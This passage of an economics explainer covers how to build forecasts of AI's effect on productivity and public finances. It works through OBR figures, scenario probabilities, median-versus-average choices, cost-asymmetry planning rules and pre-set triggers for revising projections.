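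The choice of historical growth rate matters even more over the whole period since 2019. Output per hour is 0.7 percent above where the long-run rate would have put it and 5.4 percent above where the 2007–2019 rate would have. The larger gap would be a substantial surprise for a budget forecaster. Little of it can be due to AI, though, because about half the period had passed before ChatGPT became widely used, and the studies by Luck and by Federal Reserve economists trace most of the recent pickup to other causes.

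There are so many productivity series that people can usually find one to support whichever view they already hold about whether AI is showing up in the data. Over the year, for example, productivity rose 5.0 percent in nonfinancial corporations but fell 0.1 percent in manufacturing.

### What a large surprise and a small one imply together

People who badly underestimated AI in 2025 made at most a small error about productivity in 2026. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters predicted no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Over a year or two, then, leaving breakthroughs out of an economic projection has added very little error.

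Forecasters who predicted productivity correctly may have made two errors that cancelled out. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to improve by one unit and each unit to add 0.2 points to productivity growth. AI instead improved by three units, and productivity growth rose by 0.2 points. The productivity forecast was correct only because the forecaster underestimated AI progress by a factor of three and overestimated the short-run effect of each unit by the same factor. Correcting only the first error would have raised the forecast to 0.6 points and made it less accurate. A forecaster who revises the assumption about AI progress therefore also needs to re-examine its assumed effect on productivity.

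People outside economics seem to give that link little thought. Sacher and colleagues found that Anthropic staff and American workers disagree widely about what AI will be able to do, but that both groups associate AI doing more of their own work with higher unemployment in much the same way. The productivity record so far gives some reason to doubt that the link is so direct, at least within a year or two.

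AI capability may still be affecting productivity. If productivity growth normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year, reliably detecting a half-point increase in annual growth from AI would take around 25 years of data. The data for 2026 are compatible both with no effect from AI and with an effect several times as large as CBO's allowance.

The surprises of 2025 and 2026 may still show up in the economic figures. The third quarter ended six days before OpenAI released its mathematical results, and firms will need years to use the models that produced them. If diffusion takes as long as it did before, the economic effects of an advance that comes three years early will also come three years early.

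Forecasts of AI capability that left out breakthroughs have mostly been too low, so the objection that leaving them out is itself a forecast is well supported for capability. There is hardly any evidence yet for output and jobs. The first ten-year projections published after ChatGPT's release run to 2032 or 2033, and the years in which an error about AI would matter most are still ahead.

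## Building the projection: central case, scenarios and rules for revision

Governments set budgets every year, so forecasters cannot wait until the 2030s to learn whether the surprises in AI will reach output and jobs. They can leave undated advances out of the central case and still tell readers how likely those advances are and how much difference they would make. The steps come in this order:

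1. Decide what the projection is for and how many years it covers.
2. List the developments that could matter, and separate those with a date from those without one.
3. Build the central case from existing technology, its diffusion and measured trends.
4. Put undated advances in scenarios, each with a probability.
5. Publish, alongside the numbers, what evidence would lead to a revision.

### Purpose and horizon

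The OBR publishes five-year forecasts and fifty-year scenarios for different purposes. By law it has to assess whether the British government is on course to meet its fiscal targets, which requires a precise central forecast for a particular year. The fifty-year scenarios in its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) show how much policy would have to change to keep the public finances sustainable. They assume unchanged policy, and nearly all of them end with unsustainable finances. The OBR tells readers not to treat them as forecasts, because some future government would almost certainly act first.

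A projection's horizon affects which assumptions matter. The OBR expects trend productivity growth of 1.1 percent a year in 2031, but its fifty-year baseline assumes an average of 1.4 percent. That difference of 0.3 points changes output per hour by 1.5 percent over five years and by 16 percent over fifty. In the same way, an undated advance that would hardly affect a five-year budget could dominate a pension plan.

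### Sorting developments and building the central case

What matters in the second step is whether anything fixes the timing of a development, however impressive it would be.

| Development | What fixes its timing | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre under construction | Contracts and a planned power connection | Central case, with the usual delay |
| Firms adopting AI that already exists | Surveys of past adoption | Central case |
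| Better algorithms at the measured pace | Past data | Central case, with an error range |
| Drugs in Phase 3 trials | Trial timetables | Central case, reduced for likely failures |
| A training method nobody has found | Nothing | Scenario |
| Robots that can do most manual work | Nothing | Scenario |

The drugs have dates but may still fail. Nobody can say whether a particular drug will win approval, but the share of a large group that will is fairly predictable, so a central case can include that share.

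Adoption needs some care, because a share cannot exceed 100 percent. In September 2026, 30 percent of British businesses reported using at least one kind of AI, up from 15 percent two years earlier, according to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026). If the share kept doubling every two years, it would reach 170 percent by September 2031. A straight line gives 68 percent. Converting the shares with ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), as for test scores, and extending that line gives 80 percent. (Two observations are very few, so the forecaster should publish a wide range around any of these figures.)

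A forecaster could infer little about output even from 80 percent adoption, since Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. The forecaster needs a separate assumption about how much adoption raises productivity. The OBR states its assumption that AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term, so a reader who expects zero or 0.5 can substitute that number. The rest of the central case comes from measured trends, which already include past breakthroughs, so the forecaster should not add another breakthrough.

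### Three scenarios worked through

The next table combines the probabilities that economists gave in the survey by Karger and colleagues with growth rates chosen only for illustration.

| AI progress | Probability | Growth a year (illustrative) | Output after ten years (start = 100) | Compared with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 1.8% | 119.5 | −1.9% |
| Moderate | 47% | 2.0% | 121.9 | – |
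| Rapid | 14% | 3.5% | 141.1 | +16% |
| Average of the three | | | 123.7 | +1.4% |

To find the median, line up the outcomes from lowest to highest and add up their probabilities. The slow scenario takes the total to 39 percent and the moderate one takes it to 86, so the halfway point falls in the moderate scenario. The average weights each outcome by its probability:

0.39 × 119.5 + 0.47 × 121.9 + 0.14 × 141.1 = 123.7

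Average output is 1.4 percent above the median, although output in the rapid case is 16 percent above the median. No scenario produces the average outcome, which corresponds to growth of 2.15 percent a year over ten years, only 0.15 percentage points more than in the moderate case.

These results depend on the growth rates. The example uses 2.0 percent for moderate progress, which Karger and colleagues report as the typical medium-run baseline of government agencies and private forecasters. It therefore assumes that those baselines already allow for moderate progress in AI. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives higher figures from the surveyed economists, whose median growth forecasts for 2050 were 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.8 with moderate and 3.5 with rapid. If growth ran at those rates for ten years, the average would be 1.9 percent *below* the median,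 because the slow scenario would lie far below the moderate one and the rapid scenario only 7 percent above it. A forecaster therefore has to calculate whether the average is above or below the median.

A single growth rate for the rapid scenario would also hide a wide range of possible outcomes. In that scenario, the economists' 80 percent range for growth in 2050 ran from 1.0 to 7.0 percent a year. Ten years at the lower rate would leave output 9 percent below the central case, and ten years at the higher rate would leave it 61 percent above. Some economists mentioned social unrest, war, or large numbers of people leaving work as reasons very capable AI might not bring fast growth. A sensible projection would include at least two versions of the rapid scenario, one with high growth and one without.

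The probabilities also predate OpenAI's mathematical results, because the survey closed in February 2026. Suppose a forecaster now doubles the chance of rapid progress to 28 percent and lowers the chance of moderate progress to 33 percent. The median stays the same, but the average rises from 1.4 to 3.6 percent above it. Anyone who saw only the central case would not know that the forecaster had changed the probabilities.

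### When to use the median, the average or the extreme case

The right figure depends on what it costs to be wrong in each direction. Suppose a planner has to choose an amount of something, such as training places. Each missing unit costs u, and each unused one costs o. Adding one more unit saves u if demand turns out higher than the plan and wastes o if it turns out lower. The planner should keep adding units until the two expected amounts are equal, which happens when

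chance that demand is below the plan = u ÷ (u + o)

If a shortage costs as much as a surplus, the planner should use the median. If a shortage costs nine times as much, the planner should use the 90th percentile. In the example, the rapid scenario covers everything above the 86th percentile, so a planner should prepare for it once a shortage costs more than about six times as much as a surplus (0.86 ÷ 0.14).

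The average is the right figure for expected costs, because a government that makes many uncertain promises can offset the expensive ones against the cheap ones. Suppose it promises $20,000 to every worker who loses a job to AI, and that ten million people would qualify in the rapid scenario and nobody in the other two. The median cost is zero, so a budget based on the median would record no cost for the promise. The average cost is $28 billion, and the cost in the rapid scenario is $200 billion. The government should record $28 billion when it compares the promise with other uses of the money, and should also check that it could borrow $200 billion.

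A debt plan should start from median output rather than the average, even though the average is a fair summary of the three scenarios. If a finance ministry planned its spending around the average, there would be an 86 percent chance of output falling short of the plan, by 1.4 percent in the moderate case and 3.3 percent in the slow one. The ministry would then have to borrow more, raise taxes or cut spending in a hurry. A cautious ministry would also check that it could cope with the slow case.

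A plan for job losses has to consider the rapid scenario, at the other end of the range. In that scenario, the surveyed economists expected labour force participation to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050, and they attributed about half of the decline, or ten million jobs, to AI. If the other scenarios brought no such losses, a plan based on the median would prepare for none. A plan based on the average would prepare for 1.4 million lost jobs, which is too many without rapid progress and far too few with it.

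By the rule above, preparing for all ten million makes sense if leaving a worker without help costs more than six times as much as keeping an unused place ready. That ratio is plausible for legislation and payment systems, which cost little to keep in reserve, but less so for training centres with permanent staff. A government could therefore prepare legislation and payment systems for ten million people, and training centres for fewer.

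Speed matters too, because ten million jobs lost over 25 years would be 400,000 a year, but over four years would be 2.5 million a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In its modest scenario, unemployment rises by a tenth of a percentage point. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that retraining programmes, portable benefits and funding for better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. A government that waited for layoffs before starting this work would be too late to help the first people affected.

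### A sensitivity test from the OBR

A forecaster who does not want to build full scenarios can change one assumption and see how much the result moves. In October 2026 the OBR reported that if productivity growth were 0.5 percentage points higher than forecast, borrowing could be as much as £50 billion a year lower. If growth were 0.5 points lower, borrowing could be £40 billion higher.

These numbers are for the financial year 2030–31 and come from two scenarios in the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025). In both, the full 0.5-point difference appears only at the end of the forecast.

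| In 2030–31, compared with the central forecast | Higher productivity | Lower productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in productivity growth | +0.4 points a year | −0.3 points a year |
| Size of the economy in cash terms | +2.6% | −2.0% |
| Tax and other receipts | +£44 billion | −£34 billion |
| Public spending | −£5.0 billion | +£3.9 billion |
| Borrowing | about £49 billion lower | about £38 billion higher |

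Borrowing changes by about £19 billion for each 1% change in the size of the economy in both the high-productivity and low-productivity scenarios. The high-productivity scenario lowers borrowing by more than the low-productivity scenario raises it because its productivity growth is, on average, further from the central forecast.

Suppose a forecast assumes that AI's contribution to British productivity growth rises evenly to 0.2 percentage points over five years, adding about 0.6 percent to output by the fifth year. Based on that £19 billion figure, borrowing would be about £11 billion higher than forecast if the extra output failed to appear.

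The test relies on some strong assumptions. The OBR spreads the change evenly across wages, profits and spending, although wages are taxed much more heavily than profits in its forecasts. If AI raised profits and held down wages, receipts would rise by less. The OBR also assumes that the government would leave its cash spending on departments unchanged, which is hard to imagine in a much richer economy. The higher-productivity scenario combines a larger boost from AI with a recovery from earlier shocks, so the £50 billion is not an estimate of what AI alone is worth to the Treasury.

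The October forecast also shows how large a margin the government would need to plan for an outcome worse than the median. The government's target is to cover day-to-day spending from revenue in 2029–30. The OBR's central forecast meets it with £15 billion to spare, which gives a 56 percent chance of success. A 60 percent chance would require a margin of about £25 billion, and a 70 percent chance about £50 billion. In the 2025 test, lower productivity worsened the 2029–30 balance by £28 billion, almost twice the present margin.

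### Deciding in advance what would change the projection

Without published rules for revision, readers cannot tell whether a forecaster changed a number because of new evidence or because of pressure from a minister. The rules can be short:

| Evidence | What the forecaster reconsiders |
|---|---|
| A data centre opens a year late | Its date in the central case |
| Firms can buy a system based on a method that was previously undated | Whether to move it from a scenario to the central case, with time for adoption |
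| A measured trend changes pace and passes a test for false alarms | The trend and its error range |
| AI reaches a capability named in advance | The probabilities of the scenarios |
| Productivity growth over three years falls outside the published range | The central growth rate |

For the fourth row, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two possible signs: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would call for a review of any assumption that very capable AI is still far off.

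Forecasters can agree beforehand on how much such a sign should matter. Suppose the probability that AI completes a several-week software project by the end of 2028 is 90 percent if progress is rapid, 40 percent if it is moderate and 5 percent if it is slow. (These three numbers are invented.) Multiplying each by the scenario's original probability gives 0.126, 0.188 and 0.0195, which add up to about 0.334. If AI completes such a project by then, the new probability of rapid progress is 0.126 ÷ 0.334, or 38 percent.

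| | Now | If AI completes the project | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 6% | 56% |
| Moderate | 47% | 56% | 42% |
| Rapid | 14% | 38% | 2% |
| Median output after ten years | 121.9 | 121.9 | 119.5 |
| Average output after ten years | 123.7 | 129.0 | 121.0 |

The chance of rapid progress almost triples if AI succeeds, but the central case does not change. If AI fails, the central case falls by 1.9 percent, because the slow scenario becomes more likely than not. The central case can stay the same after important news and change when there has been none, so a forecaster has to publish the probabilities at every update.

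The RAND report warns against letting such thresholds trigger automatic responses. They are hard to define in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI has crossed them. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. A threshold can more safely trigger a review, after which the forecaster publishes an explanation even if nothing changes.

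Forecasters need to be especially patient with economic data because statisticians revise them. IPPR's *Navigating in the fog*, a paper from a British think tank, argued that cutting the OBR's productivity forecast would be premature and lead to damaging tax rises or spending cuts. Before the pandemic, statisticians typically revised annual productivity growth up or down by about 0.6 points within three years of the first estimate. The OBR cut its forecast by 0.3 points in November 2025.

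Ten months later, Britain's statistics office published a new way of measuring working hours, which counts more annual leave. On the new measure, output per hour grew by 1.0 percent a year from 2010 to 2024, instead of 0.4 percent. This makes the OBR's past forecasts look less over-optimistic and supports IPPR's warning about the data. However, growth in output per worker was revised only from 0.6 to 0.7 percent, and the OBR considers that the measure that matters for tax revenue. A trigger for a budget forecast should therefore use output per worker.

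Looking at individual industries also helps, because the OBR suggests that a boost from AI might appear first in the industries that produce it and later in those that adopt it. In information and communication, output per worker grew by 7.6 percent a year from late 2024 to mid-2026, up from 1.3 percent in the previous period. But growth also rose in hotels and restaurants, from −3.3 to 3.2 percent, and slowed to −1.3 percent in administrative and support services, which include a lot of office work. This pattern doesn't look like the effect of AI alone, so it would not justify moving the central case.

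### Is a central case without breakthroughs biased?

If breakthroughs mostly raise output, a central case that excludes them will be too low on average. In the worked example, the gap is 1.4 percent after ten years. The forecaster can correct for this by publishing the average beside the median. Raising the central case to the average would make it too high with 86 percent probability.

Other economic shocks also have no date. The OBR assumes no future shocks, good or bad, in its central forecast (*Forecast evaluation report*, 2026). Britain has had a financial crisis, a pandemic and two energy shocks in under twenty years, and the OBR's range of outcomes is skewed towards more borrowing. A forecaster who added the expected gain from AI breakthroughs but ignored the expected loss from the next pandemic would replace one bias with another.

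The objection is much stronger when there are several possible breakthroughs. A forecaster who considered the twenty advances in the earlier example one at a time would leave out all of them, because each has only a 10 percent chance of arriving. But if they are independent, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one arrives, so the median outcome includes a breakthrough. If they all depend on a shared tool, the chance is only 20 percent. The forecaster should therefore estimate the chance that at least one arrives in time to matter before excluding undated advances.

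### Are the probabilities falsely precise?

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty. A champagne maker faces risk because he does not know which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Uncertainty applies to events so unusual that there is no group of similar cases from which to calculate a frequency. AI that outperforms people at most tasks has never existed, so the 14 percent is an opinion rather than a measured frequency.

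Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is a good reason to distrust the second digit of "14 percent", but a weaker reason to publish no probability at all. Planners still have to decide how much to prepare, and each decision implies a probability. For example, a government that prepares nothing for rapid progress is acting as if the chance of it were very low.

A better response is to try a range of probabilities and see whether the decision changes. The middle half of the surveyed economists put the chance of rapid progress between 7 and 20 percent. If the other two scenarios keep their original proportions, average output is 0.3 percent above the median at a 7 percent chance and 2.4 percent above it at a 20 percent chance. For the job-loss plan, preparing for the rapid case makes sense at a 7 percent chance if a shortage costs more than 13 times as much as a surplus, and at a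 20 percent chance if it costs more than 4 times as much. If the true ratio is 20, preparing is worthwhile across the whole range, so the planner doesn't need to settle on a probability. If the ratio is 8, the decision depends on the probability, and better evidence would be worth gathering.

Knight's point applies even more strongly to events that nobody has listed. In July 2020 the OBR published three scenarios for the pandemic. The central one was reasonably accurate about the short term, but none of them included the inflation that followed or the energy shock of 2022. For 2024–25, the central scenario put borrowing at £116 billion, and the actual figure was £152 billion. Spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario, but receipts were also £180 billion higher, so the error in borrowing was much smaller than either of these errors.

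The three AI probabilities add up to 100 percent only because the survey asked which scenario would be the closest match. A forecaster who defines scenarios more strictly should keep some probability, perhaps 5 or 10 percent, for outcomes that fit none of them.

### Do readers ignore scenarios?

British finance ministers seem to plan close to the central forecast. The OBR says its analysis of risks is at least as important as that forecast, yet the present £15 billion margin is only about half the average that finance ministers have left since 2010. The RAND report suggests that decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because they cannot tell from a 20 percent chance of some event whether anything they do would change it.

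A scenario can also attract too much attention. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published an essay, written as if in June 2028, in which AI agents have replaced huge numbers of office workers and consumer spending has collapsed. Its opening, which appears in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", but shares still fell. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The trading firm Citadel Securities issued a rebuttal within days, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

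These cases suggest that readers respond to vivid stories and to numbers they have to use. Forecasters can use both tendencies by printing each scenario's probability in the same table as the central case and linking it to a decision. "A 14 percent chance of rapid AI progress" is easy to forget, but a minister who reads that there is "a 14 percent chance that this unemployment scheme will need ten million places" knows what to ask for.

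### Common faults and how to spot them

Some projections include a breakthrough only implicitly, as a high growth rate. A reader can check for one by adding up what each stated cause contributes and seeing whether any growth is left unexplained. The OBR's 2025 forecast had TFP growth rising by 0.5 percentage points, from 0.3 percent in 2026 to 0.8 percent in 2030. The OBR attributed the rise to AI, planning reforms and the fading of past shocks. It put AI's contribution at about 0.2 points. If that figure is right, the reader still has to judge whether the other two causes could account for the remaining 0.3.

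If a forecaster doesn't give the causes behind a projection, the reader can work backwards to find what it assumes. For example, growth of 2.6 percent a year would raise output from 100 to 129.3 in ten years. If the illustrative scenarios above are about right and the projection is meant as an average, it implies a 42 percent chance of rapid progress, three times the probability the economists gave. If it is meant as the most likely path, it assumes progress well beyond the moderate scenario.

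The second fault, quoting a scenario as a forecast, can usually be spotted by a missing "if". Korinek and colleagues worked out an extreme scenario in which growth reaches 15 percent a year, but a headline saying they expect 15 percent growth would be false. Conditions can get lost even within a single document. In its October 2026 summary, the OBR gave the £50 billion and £40 billion figures without a year, and it explained only in the last chapter that they refer to 2030–31 and come from a forecast made eleven months earlier.

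If a forecaster never revises a central case, or revises it too little, outcomes keep falling on the same side of it, and any revisions go in the same direction. Over the ten years to March 2025, the OBR lowered its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from about 2.2 percent to 1¼ percent. In November 2025, it cut the assumption again, to 1.0 percent. It had made similar or larger downward revisions in five earlier forecasts.

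If a forecaster takes full account of the evidence each time, the next revision should be about as likely to go up as down. Six revisions in a row in the same direction would then happen by chance only one time in 32. A forecaster who notices such a run has probably been adjusting too cautiously and should consider a larger change next time.
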